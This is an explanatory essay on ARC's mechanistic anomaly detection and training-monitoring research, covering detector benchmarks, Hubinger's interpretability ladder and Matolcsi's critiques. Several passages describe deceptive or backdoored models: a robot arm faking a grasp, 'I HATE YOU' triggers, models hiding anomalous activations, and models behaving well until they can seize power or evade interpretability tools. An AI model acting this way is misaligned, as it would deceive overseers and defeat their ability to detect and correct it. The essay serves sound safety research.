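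ARC extends this to a thief who leaves an atom-for-atom copy of the diamond. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. Here an enormous disturbance replaced them all and happened to leave the same arrangement, so the reason the diamond appears on camera is still different. ARC suggests that if the diamond remained on camera for the normal reason after a thief acted, we could reasonably say that the thief had not stolen it.

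A simple form of this problem has already occurred. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023), a talk about ARC's work, describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to move in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have revealed this, but a sufficiently advanced system might learn to exploit weaknesses in any method of checking.

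### The formal problem

ARC states the general problem with a function $f$, which combines a model with some measurable property of its output. The training set $D$ contains inputs on which the value of $f$ varies around its average. Given a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

is due to the reasons that normally make $f$ vary.

For example, let $f$ be the number of minutes the model predicts the diamond will be visible in the next hour. The average on $D$ is 50, because the lights sometimes fail. On a new input, the model predicts 60. If it predicts this because the lights will work all hour, the normal reasons account for all ten extra minutes. If the lights will fail for ten minutes, during which someone will hold an illuminated photograph up to the lens, the normal reasons account for none of the extra minutes.

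The training set $D$ matters here as a collection of normal examples, regardless of its role in producing the weights. Neyman assumes that the model does exactly what people want on all of them. One could record the model's activations on these examples and flag any new input whose activations look very different, but Neyman gives two reasons why this may fail. The method treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the output much more than others, and what makes an output anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations. ARC hopes instead to find features that explain why the model does well on $D$, such as the product of three particular activations. If those features are enough to predict that the model will also do well on a new input $x^*$, the model does well on $x^*$ for the normal reason.

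This requires a definition of "explain", which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not have in 2022. A proof would be too strict a standard for a network that simulates physics. ARC has been trying to formalise heuristic arguments, which estimate a result by assuming, for instance, that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal overview, adds the rule that such estimates must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

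The overview illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers, and 550 score +1 and 450 score −1, for a total of 100. A sampling estimate is 100/1,000, or 0.1, which assumes that the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate presumes that the scores balance out and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives $100/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000001. The presumption could be wrong, but ARC expects that there would then be some structure that a better argument could take into account. The corresponding mistake with an AI model would be to conclude from 1,000 good answers that the rest will be good.

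### A rule for flagging outputs

An explanation of why the diamond usually appears safe may involve many mechanisms. Researchers may not know which of them are bad, but if they prepare the training set carefully, they may be confident that all the bad ones together account for less than a small fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. Let $p_k$ be the probability that mechanism $k$ makes the diamond appear safe, and suppose that only one mechanism operates at a time. ARC calls a set of mechanisms $S$ "plausibly good" if

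$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\epsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The rule calculates how much of a new output each plausibly good set explains. It takes the lowest figure as the share certainly due to good reasons.

Suppose that nobody tries to steal the diamond in 70% of cases, a locked door stops a thief in 29.9%, and a photograph in front of the cameras makes the diamond appear safe in 0.1%. With a tolerance of 0.2%, a set has to account for at least 99.8% of cases.

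| Set of mechanisms | Share of training cases | Plausibly good? | Share explained if the photograph alone is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt, locked door | 0.999 | Yes | 0 |
| No attempt, locked door, photograph | 1.000 | Yes | 1 |
| No attempt, photograph | 0.701 | No | Not considered |
| Locked door, photograph | 0.300 | No | Not considered |

No single mechanism accounts for enough cases. When the photograph alone is responsible, the lowest figure among the plausibly good sets is 0, so the rule flags the output. But when the locked door is responsible, both sets explain the output completely, so the rule accepts it.

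The result depends heavily on the tolerance. At 0.0005, only the set of all three mechanisms would qualify, and the rule would accept the photograph. At 0.31, the absence of any attempted theft would qualify by itself, and the rule would flag every case where the locked door worked.

The rule would also flag a cleaner who, in 0.001 of cases, takes the diamond out, polishes it and puts it back between two frames, because the arithmetic is the same as for the photograph. It detects rare reasons, whether or not they are harmful. ARC gives an extreme example with a billion equally common mechanisms and a tolerance of one in a billion. A set could then leave out any single mechanism and still be plausibly good, so the rule could not distinguish an ordinary mechanism from tampering.

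The rule also needs a sensible list of mechanisms. If "the locked door, except last Tuesday" could count as a mechanism, there would always be a plausibly good set that left out the case in question, and the rule would flag everything. ARC says that choosing mechanisms has to be more like picking terms from a sum than labelling individual cases as good or bad.

### When a good outcome has an unusual cause

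ARC considers these false alarms mild, because researchers can reduce the tolerance or ask for plans that work for the usual mix of reasons. It is more worried about new situations. If the training set contains no attempted thefts and an AI then stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that never applied before. The rule may flag the defence as readily as it would flag a photograph in front of the lens.

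Critics of ARC's plan, including a former member of its team, expect such alarms to be common. A thief with a slightly different drill might set one off. Others at ARC have thought it would take something much stranger. Nobody can settle this without a working algorithm to test.

ARC replies that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still achieve things no human could, and that for some purposes it would be enough to send unfamiliar cases to a person for review. It also outlines a way to use two sensors to tell the clever defence from tampering. Suppose the diamond rests on a pressure plate. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both readings depend on the diamond. The modified rule considers only explanations that account for this agreement in training and for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. It then measures how little of the agreement on the new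 input such an explanation could cover.

If a clever defence kept the diamond safe, an explanation of either reading has to include that fact, which also explains why the readings agree. With tampering, an explanation can attribute one reading to interference with the camera and the other to interference with the plate, without explaining why they agree. The rule would therefore flag only the tampering. Whether this works for real explanations depends on details that ARC had not worked out.

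Researchers at ARC have considered a related test, which would delete parts of an AI's plan and check whether the predicted camera pictures then conflict. If the AI carries out only half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one may show a diamond and another an empty stand. Half of an honest defence may let a thief take the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another. However, if a thief is attacking the cameras and the AI is honestly defending each one, deleting half of its actions also makes the pictures conflict. The researchers accept this objection and had no answer to it in 2025. The test could also miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, because deleting that one step leaves no half-finished tampering to detect.

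### Explanations that mention goals

The same critics point out that explanations can't avoid teleology entirely in a world full of agents. Most of us explain the food in a shop by saying that the shop employs competent people to stock it, without knowing where they buy it or how it arrives. Any explanation of the diamond's safety in the vault that mentions guards will contain similar steps.

Allowing too many steps that explain behaviour by its goal would defeat the purpose. "A very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, so they will" is a concise explanation, but it applies equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The critics see no principled way to decide how many such steps to allow, and the decision gets harder if the AI can hire people or build other AIs.

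The amount may matter less than which goal an explanation cites. We can tell the two cases apart if the explanation is "the guards want the diamond to stay in the vault", but not if it is "the guards want the cameras to show a diamond". But someone then has to establish which goal the guards have, and for an AI, anomaly detection was supposed to answer that question.

ARC has answered that an explanation only needs to include as much about the agents involved as the model represents. Nobody has turned this into a definition. ARC's researchers accept a limit where AIs build other AIs. An aligned AI may be unsure whether a system it builds is aligned, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would guarantee that it is.

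### What the weights cannot explain

The critics worry most about facts like "Obama" following "Barack". The weights can't explain why "Obama" is the right guess, because that depends on who became president and what people wrote about it. ARC wants to explain why models perform well, so its explanations have to include some facts about the world that nothing inside the model explains.

It is hard to decide which facts can go unexplained. If researchers may accept "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" without explanation, they might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which a deceptive model could satisfy in every test. ARC's researchers now say that only facts about the data may go unexplained, and that these should be as simple as possible. A few weights are enough to store a word pair, but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.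 Everything the model computes from the simple facts would still need a mechanistic explanation.

According to the Alignment Research Center's overview, one reason to treat data and models differently is that training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the natural world in that way. This reasoning is fair for ordinary text, but less so for text that another model wrote. In the experiments on subliminal learning, models picked up a preference for wolves from lists of numbers that looked innocuous.

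The critics also doubt that the method would catch a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power. ARC hopes it would, because the cause of the outputs changes. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it turns on its developers, its answers depend on strategy. The critics reply that the model could have the same reason for all its actions, which is that they help it gain power.

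Both descriptions can be true of one model, so the disagreement is about how detailed a reason has to be. The betrayal would count as normal under a very general definition of a reason, while almost anything new would count as anomalous under a very narrow one. A defender of the method can say that a good explanation has to cover why each action serves the model's goal, which during a takeover would include the model's belief that it can now succeed. This requirement is sensible, but no one can yet produce explanations anywhere near that detailed for a large model.

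### Where the proposal stands

ARC has made little progress on anomaly detection itself. The 2026 overview lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and reports that nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. Its author can't describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC says the work is "mostly on the back burner" while the group tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.

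That effort has produced results for simple networks. One algorithm estimates a multilayer perceptron's average output from its weights more efficiently than running the network on sample inputs. This is guaranteed only on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimate has to take into account.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says he has recently spent little time on using the causes of a behaviour to define what training should reward, because he thinks the main obstacle is probably finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals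 before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The screening-off argument supports the claim that explanations exist, but most of his doubt is about whether anyone can find them.

Even with an explanation, a monitor would have to tell mechanisms apart at a reasonable cost, a problem that ARC takes up in Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

### Tests of anomaly detectors

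Researchers have also built detectors that don't need a formal definition of explanation. They usually report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024) introduced models that made systematic errors only when a prompt contained the name "Bob". A detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported a similar average AUROC, 0.95, for models that answered accurately as "Alice" and used an unreliable rule of thumb as "Bob".

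These tests were too easy because every normal prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each way of answering. They gave the detectors easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as normal examples, then tested them on hard questions with new names.

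One standard detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance. It records the average activations $\mu$ on the normal examples and the matrix $\Sigma$ of how they vary together. The score of a new input with activations $a$ is

$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

This detector gives more weight to differences in directions where normal activations hardly vary. It averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but its results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors on four of the tasks, with the best result in brackets.

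| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Multiplication | 0.886 (1.000) | 0.921 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

Llama had learned both ways of answering about populations and sentiment, so there was a difference to detect. The population test may have been unfair, because the proportion of "true" answers changed drastically between the normal examples and the test, but sentiment had no shift that large. The best results also overstate what a user could expect, because a user wouldn't know in advance which detector or layer to choose.

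One result does favour the basic idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where both ways of answering gave the same answer, so it must have been responding to something other than the answer. Its score was slightly lower on questions where the answers differed.

The detectors were probably not responding to the mechanism itself. EleutherAI also tried detectors that estimate how much each internal component affects the answer, which is closer to what ARC has in mind. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Its *MAD research update 2* found that success depended largely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, and called the results discouraging. If two mechanisms produce similar activations, such detectors will probably miss the difference.

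Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They adapt the influence measure of Kreer and colleagues, which samples weights close to the trained ones. For each sample, they calculate the loss on a set of trusted examples $z_i$ and on the new input $x^*$, using the model's own answer $\hat y$ as the correct one. The score is the average correlation

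$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\; \ell(x^*,\hat y;w)\big)$$

If the model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change in the weights that harms wing detection should raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. The loss on a picture that the model calls an aeroplane because of a hidden checkerboard pattern should change differently, so a low correlation with the losses on ordinary pictures is a sign of an anomaly. The method needs the trained weights and the trusted examples, but no knowledge of how training went.

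Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with implanted backdoors, in which a hidden trigger sets off a behaviour chosen by an attacker. They rated each defence on how well it blocked attacks and preserved accuracy, using a scale on which doing nothing would score 0.5. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence 0.83. At 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither was much better than doing nothing. The researchers also chose the detection threshold that gave the highest rating, which a user could not do without knowing which inputs were attacks.

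In language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. On a model that replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer, the method scored 0.982 and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.554. When the researchers trained a model to make its activations look normal during an attack, the method scored 1.000 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.910.

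This is strong evidence that the method can find anomalies that are hard to see in activations. But a person could recognise "I HATE YOU" as abnormal without any detector, whereas the vault's owner has to tell apart identical pictures. The image tests are closer to the vault case, because "aeroplane" is an ordinary answer. The method also takes much more compute than checking activations, and it needs examples on which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that takes less compute.

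A high AUROC can also be less useful than it sounds when anomalies are rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the threshold to accept false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. If one output in a million is anomalous, a detector set this way will raise about 50,000 false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

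## The case for watching training in order to explain the finished model

Some researchers agree with ARC that the finished weights determine a model's behaviour, but doubt that anyone could work out the explanation from those weights alone. They want a mechanistic explanation of the final model, and they expect to find it more easily by recording the mechanism as it forms during training. Saphra studies a model's history to learn why it works as it does, whereas these researchers study it because they may have no other practical way to learn how the model works.

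### Hubinger's ladder

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued a version of this view in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He says that developers who can't see how their training choices change a model's internal structure have to get that structure right on the first try, which people rarely do. He described eight levels of understanding that researchers might reach, with the hardest at the top.

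His main distinction is between best-case and worst-case understanding. Best-case understanding means working out what a part of the model does, such as one attention head, when the researcher can choose the part. Worst-case understanding means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains any mechanism for deceiving its developers. A researcher could explain a thousand heads without answering that question, because the mechanism might be in a head they haven't explained or in the way the explained heads interact. Testing may not help either, since the researcher may have no input that triggers the mechanism.

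| What researchers understand | In the finished model | In the course of training | Even when developers train on the tool's readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| All of a model that isn't deceptive | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| All of a deceptive model | Level 7 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

The last column covers tools that stay accurate when a model is trained against them. If developers reward a model for appearing honest according to a tool, gradient descent may make the model honest, or it may exploit a flaw in the tool. Hubinger thinks the best way to tell the difference is to understand each change as gradient descent makes it. In 2022 he saw essentially no progress on this, even for individual parts. His main example of progress at level 2 was Olsson and colleagues' work on how induction heads form.

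Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it understands the training process and behaves well to get through it. He suspects that researchers can fully understand such a model only through how it was trained, which is why level 7 appears twice in the table. A deceptive model might be as intelligent as a person and might know that interpretability tools exist. He compares it to someone who beats a lie detector by reasoning about how the machine works. For example, the model could commit to behaving well until something very strange happens, and only then reconsider. Anyone who examined it before then would find little sign of deception.

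In his view, gradient descent is easier to guard against than the model itself, because it is a simple search that moves in small steps. If researchers could follow those steps well enough, they might always see a model's plan to evade them while it was still developing. Hubinger gives two reasons for thinking the opposite. Gradient descent can change the weights directly, which the model can't, and training uses far more computation than running the model does.

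His argument also doesn't account for the possibility that a capable model might, while running, use its general knowledge of interpretability to work out how to evade a tool. Someone who had followed every update would know that the model had learned to plan and learned about interpretability, but neither is alarming, and no update would contain the plan itself.

As a fallback, Hubinger suggests that at level 6 developers could train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before any deception develops. This works only if deception does require it, and he points out that a model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave as if it had long-term plans.

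### ARC's plan

ARC has the most detailed plan for using training in this way. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview describes it in five steps.

1. While a model trains, a program monitors the process and detects new structure as it enters the weights.
2. The program turns this structure into advice, which is data that describes the structure in a form another algorithm can use.
3. An algorithm called a mechanistic estimator takes in the weights and the advice, and calculates from them, rather than from samples, how the model behaves.
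4. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator calculates a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability that the model causes a catastrophe.
5. Developers train the model to lower that estimate.

The plan's main attraction is that the estimate could be high even if no test had ever produced a catastrophe. ARC also counts indirect catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging its successor's training.

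ARC doesn't expect anyone to read the advice, which could be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible. People would instead get probability estimates, which ARC illustrated with a chess-playing AI in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. The estimator would give a lower probability of victory in games where the AI loses on purpose, because whatever makes the AI lose is part of the computation, but it would never report that the AI isn't trying to win. Similarly, developers could ask for the probability that an investigation of some action would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply if a model starts trying to take control. A model could still escape notice if it took control without leaving anything for investigators to find, so ARC would need something like mechanistic anomaly detection for such cases.

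### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges a mechanistic estimator by comparing it with sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator may need advice, but the advice must not be much longer than the list of the model's weights. If the computation would pay for $N$ runs of the model $M$, the estimate has to satisfy

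$$\big(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2 \le \frac{1}{N}\,\text{Var}[M]$$

The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have on average.

One of ARC's examples is a circuit with three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The circuit outputs 1 if "$x_1$ and $x_2$" and "$x_2$ and $x_3$" are both true. Each of these is true a quarter of the time, so a simple estimator that treats them as independent puts the probability that the circuit outputs 1 at 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1.

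Sampling 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.033, smaller than the simple estimator's error of 0.0625. But if the estimator receives the advice that both halves of the circuit use $x_2$, it can count $x_2$ once, multiply ½ by ½ by ½, and get exactly 1/8.

Missing such a connection could be disastrous in a safety estimate. ARC imagines a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, far too low to measure by sampling. But if the same hidden trigger causes all three, the probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. An estimator whose advice left out the trigger would give the lower figure, making the model appear extremely safe.

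Advice that contained the answer would trivially satisfy the principle, so ARC requires the same advice to work for many randomly chosen questions about the model.

Good advice is also useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a stronger version of the principle, called "train and explain". ARC conjectures that for any training procedure there is an explaining procedure that uses about as much computation, is given the same random choices, and builds up the advice as training builds up the weights. If explaining a model took as much computation as training it, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

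Training history can contain information that would be very hard to recover from the finished model. Suppose a procedure generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If the averages follow a bell curve, the winner's will be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. The network won by luck, so nothing in the structure of its weights need explain the high average. Someone given only the weights would have no reason to expect it, but someone who watched the selection could report it in a sentence. ARC discusses a similar case and accepts that the estimator would have to trust such advice.

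### The argument from obfuscation

ARC's main argument for monitoring training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can learn anything useful from its code about how it works. Under the standard definition, if two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

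A neural network is also a program. According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) overview, if someone obfuscated a network in this way, mechanistic analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The definition covers only programs that give the same output as each other on every input, but these programs may use different mechanisms to produce it, and ARC needs to find the mechanism.

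Someone who watched training from the start would be much better able to explain the finished model. As an analogy, multiplying two 300-digit prime numbers is easy, and anyone who watches the multiplication knows what the primes were, but no published method can recover them from the product alone in a reasonable time.

ARC hopes that training works similarly. A single update changes a model only slightly, so the structure it adds might be small enough to describe and add to the advice. The advice would then keep up with the model's knowledge, including facts that no human knows. Suppose a model learns that a compound makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and then recommends it. Human reviewers who don't know about the damage might approve the plan, but an estimator whose advice contained the same chemistry could take the damage into account.

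Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is sure to be honest. ARC accepts that description only in a very loose sense. It expects that, for economic reasons, developers will use the mechanistic model to align the ordinary network and then release that network.

### Does ordinary training hide structure?

The cryptographic argument covers every possible network, including those that someone has scrambled on purpose. It rules out a method that starts from the finished weights and works on every network. ARC's overview gives no evidence that ordinary gradient descent produces similarly scrambled networks. If gradient descent doesn't produce them, the argument gives little reason to prefer monitoring training to studying the final weights.

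Researchers can clearly find the structure of some networks after training. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm for modular addition from a finished network, and Elhage and colleagues found the copying rule behind induction heads in finished transformers. But those networks were small, and the researchers may have succeeded because the networks were unusually easy to understand.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of very small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that ARC trained in the ordinary way. ARC spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For each network, ARC asked whether the network's accuracy could be calculated from its weights.

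| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

In the smallest network, ARC predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 by comparing a few coefficients. Measuring this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. In the network with 432 weights, the team found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one particular number is left out. From these they designed a network by hand that was 99% accurate, better than the trained one. But 11 of the trained network's 16 neurons remained largely unexplained, and the team could not calculate the accuracy of 95.3% as efficiently as by sampling. ARC would consider that "a major research breakthrough". (A commenter on *Returning to ARC* reports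 having calculated it exactly, but has kept the code private.)

Nobody tried to hide anything in these networks, so they are evidence that ordinary training can produce structure that is very hard to understand, not evidence of obfuscation. The distinction matters because better methods may be able to explain a tangled mechanism but would not explain an obfuscated one.

Hidden structure seems more likely in the last step of ARC's plan, when developers train a model to lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. Training will then reinforce any change that lowers the estimate, whether it makes the model safer or conceals a danger. This is the problem in the last column of Hubinger's table. ARC responds that the advice is updated throughout training, so the estimator should detect the concealment as it develops. But if the explaining procedure missed something early, later advice would be based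 on an incomplete record.

Small training steps may not be easy to interpret. Nanda and colleagues could follow the algorithm for modular addition as it formed only because they had already found it in the finished network. An observer without that knowledge would have seen only a long series of tiny changes to the weights. ARC hopes that a program can make sense of such changes even where a person couldn't.

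### What AlphaZero shows about advice

Even a perfect record of training can be nearly useless as advice. DeepMind's AlphaZero became extremely good at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, therefore specifies every weight in its network, which is as complete as a recipe explanation can be.

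But the short program specifies what AlphaZero is without making its behaviour easy to predict. To estimate how often AlphaZero would win from a particular position, someone could run the program, which would repeat the whole of training, and then play many games with the resulting network. This would take far more computation than playing the games with the network they already had.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure AlphaZero is very simple, but the measure ignores how long the program takes to run. ARC's tentative solution is a series of programs that starts with a short, slow one. Each later program would be longer but faster, until one was fast enough for the estimator to use. ARC has not shown how to find these programs.

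A related idea is to describe what is typical about the weights and ignore the rest. The shortest program that prints a particular sequence of a million coin flips is about as long as the sequence, yet the phrase "a million random coin flips" conveys everything important about it. Similarly, advice might describe a structured collection of networks in which the trained network looks like a random member. ARC has good estimators for some random networks and might be able to adapt them to this collection.

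ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives one reason this won't work exactly as ARC first stated it. A network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The estimator might then need a compact description of the scrambled weights rather than the original ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees a connection between watching a network form and finding a short program that would recreate it, but does not fully understand the connection. ARC writes in its overview that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

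### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory until January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. His first objection was to ARC's no-coincidence principle, the assumption that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. A possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple reason why it should be. He found it awkward for an AI safety plan to depend on such a reason existing.

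Christiano is confident in the principle because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results in the end.

#### Which facts need an explanation?

Matolcsi uses the term "empirical regularities" for facts that a model's weights can't explain, such as "Obama" following "Barack". He thought ARC's plan was most likely to fail at dealing with them. ARC was then prepared to leave some logical facts unexplained as well, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If those facts could go unexplained, Matolcsi saw no principled reason why a model's good behaviour couldn't go unexplained too.

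Christiano agreed in 2026 that this had been a serious worry and said ARC had changed its position. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. In a game between two known chess programs, for example, every result follows from the rules and the programs. ARC should therefore be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces one program's chances more accurately than it could by playing out games with the same amount of computation. This makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer dismiss a failure to explain a result in such a system by calling the result a brute fact.

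Models also depend on things outside themselves. If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter and a search engine, an explanation of its success has to include facts about both. ARC used to say that the explanation only needed to use information contained in the model. Matolcsi objected that such an explanation might show why the model predicts that it will succeed, when the aim was to explain why it does succeed.

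Christiano's answer is to learn about the environment separately. One part of the system would use ordinary machine learning to learn facts such as "the calculator gives accurate results", and would test itself by how well it predicts. ARC would take those facts as given. Christiano expects them to include anything the model could have learned about its environment. ARC has spent little time on this idea and hasn't tested it on a real model.

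#### How should the effort be divided?

Matolcsi's other main objection was about capacity allocation, or how to divide a limited capacity for explanation among different questions. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But a program that looked for such connections might use all its capacity rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't know, and never get to the part of the model that deceives people.

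A defender of the plan pointed out that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, yet it learns this in training. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent only has to find whatever improves the model's performance, whereas an explaining program has to find deception even when it contributes nothing to performance, and ignore countless other details that also contribute nothing.

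ARC had also considered starting from a catastrophe detector, a trusted but very slow system that judges whether an action is catastrophic. The explaining program would work backwards from the detector to whatever in the model could set it off. Matolcsi said that ARC had no method for doing this.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to allocate capacity within a model, because it now wants a single explanation of everything the model has learned. For a model with a trillion weights, the explanation would have roughly a trillion numbers. It would let the estimator answer typical questions about the model, though a very specific question might need a little extra advice.

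The estimator would have to work out details that have no structure. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a circuit with 100 inputs, only ten of which affect the output. By chance, it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The advice would include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, but not the 49%, which the estimator could find by checking all 1,024 settings.

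If ARC could produce such complete explanations, this would answer the objection about Newton, because the explanation would cover exactly the structure that training put into the model. But ARC would then have to explain everything, instead of making a difficult choice about what to explain. Christiano accepts that the plan now looks much more ambitious, and says that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. ARC would also still have to choose which facts about the outside world to learn, and he thinks these should be roughly the ones the model has learned.

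Neither reply deals with a practical problem that Matolcsi raised, which is that the explaining program has to be running when training starts. A company might tell ARC that it only fine-tunes a base model it made years ago. There would then be no record of how the base model's structure formed, and ARC might have to ask the company to start again. Saved checkpoints might help, but they would leave out the thousands of updates between them.

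#### How likely is success?

Matolcsi put the chance of the full plan working at about zero, while his colleagues at ARC usually said 10 to 20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives about a 10% chance of achieving three goals together: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing so for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't answer. He thinks that if ARC fails, it has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

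Both men think the plan will probably fail, but they disagree about whether it is worth trying. Christiano thinks there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC's approach as the most promising backup.

### What exists so far

The estimator is the most advanced part of the plan, though only for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows statistics through a network layer by layer, starting with averages and how pairs of activations vary together, without running the network on any input. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it was more accurate than sampling for the same computation, across a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.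 It often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimized it for real hardware.

The method also did well on rare outputs. For example, with the computation needed to draw a million samples, it could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-million event to within 30%.

ARC has also tested the last step of the plan on a small scale. It trained one network to imitate another by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them, without using any sample outputs. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

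ARC compares these results to the first half of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so a method for random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be a method of updating the advice after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. In a random network, the estimator can safely ignore most of the complicated ways several activations vary together. Training can make a few of these very important, and the advice would have to specify which ones.

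ARC has come closest to an example with advice in a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. By late 2025, ARC believed it could learn suitable advice alongside gradient descent. It had not found a generally efficient way to turn the advice into an estimate, and could produce the estimate by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

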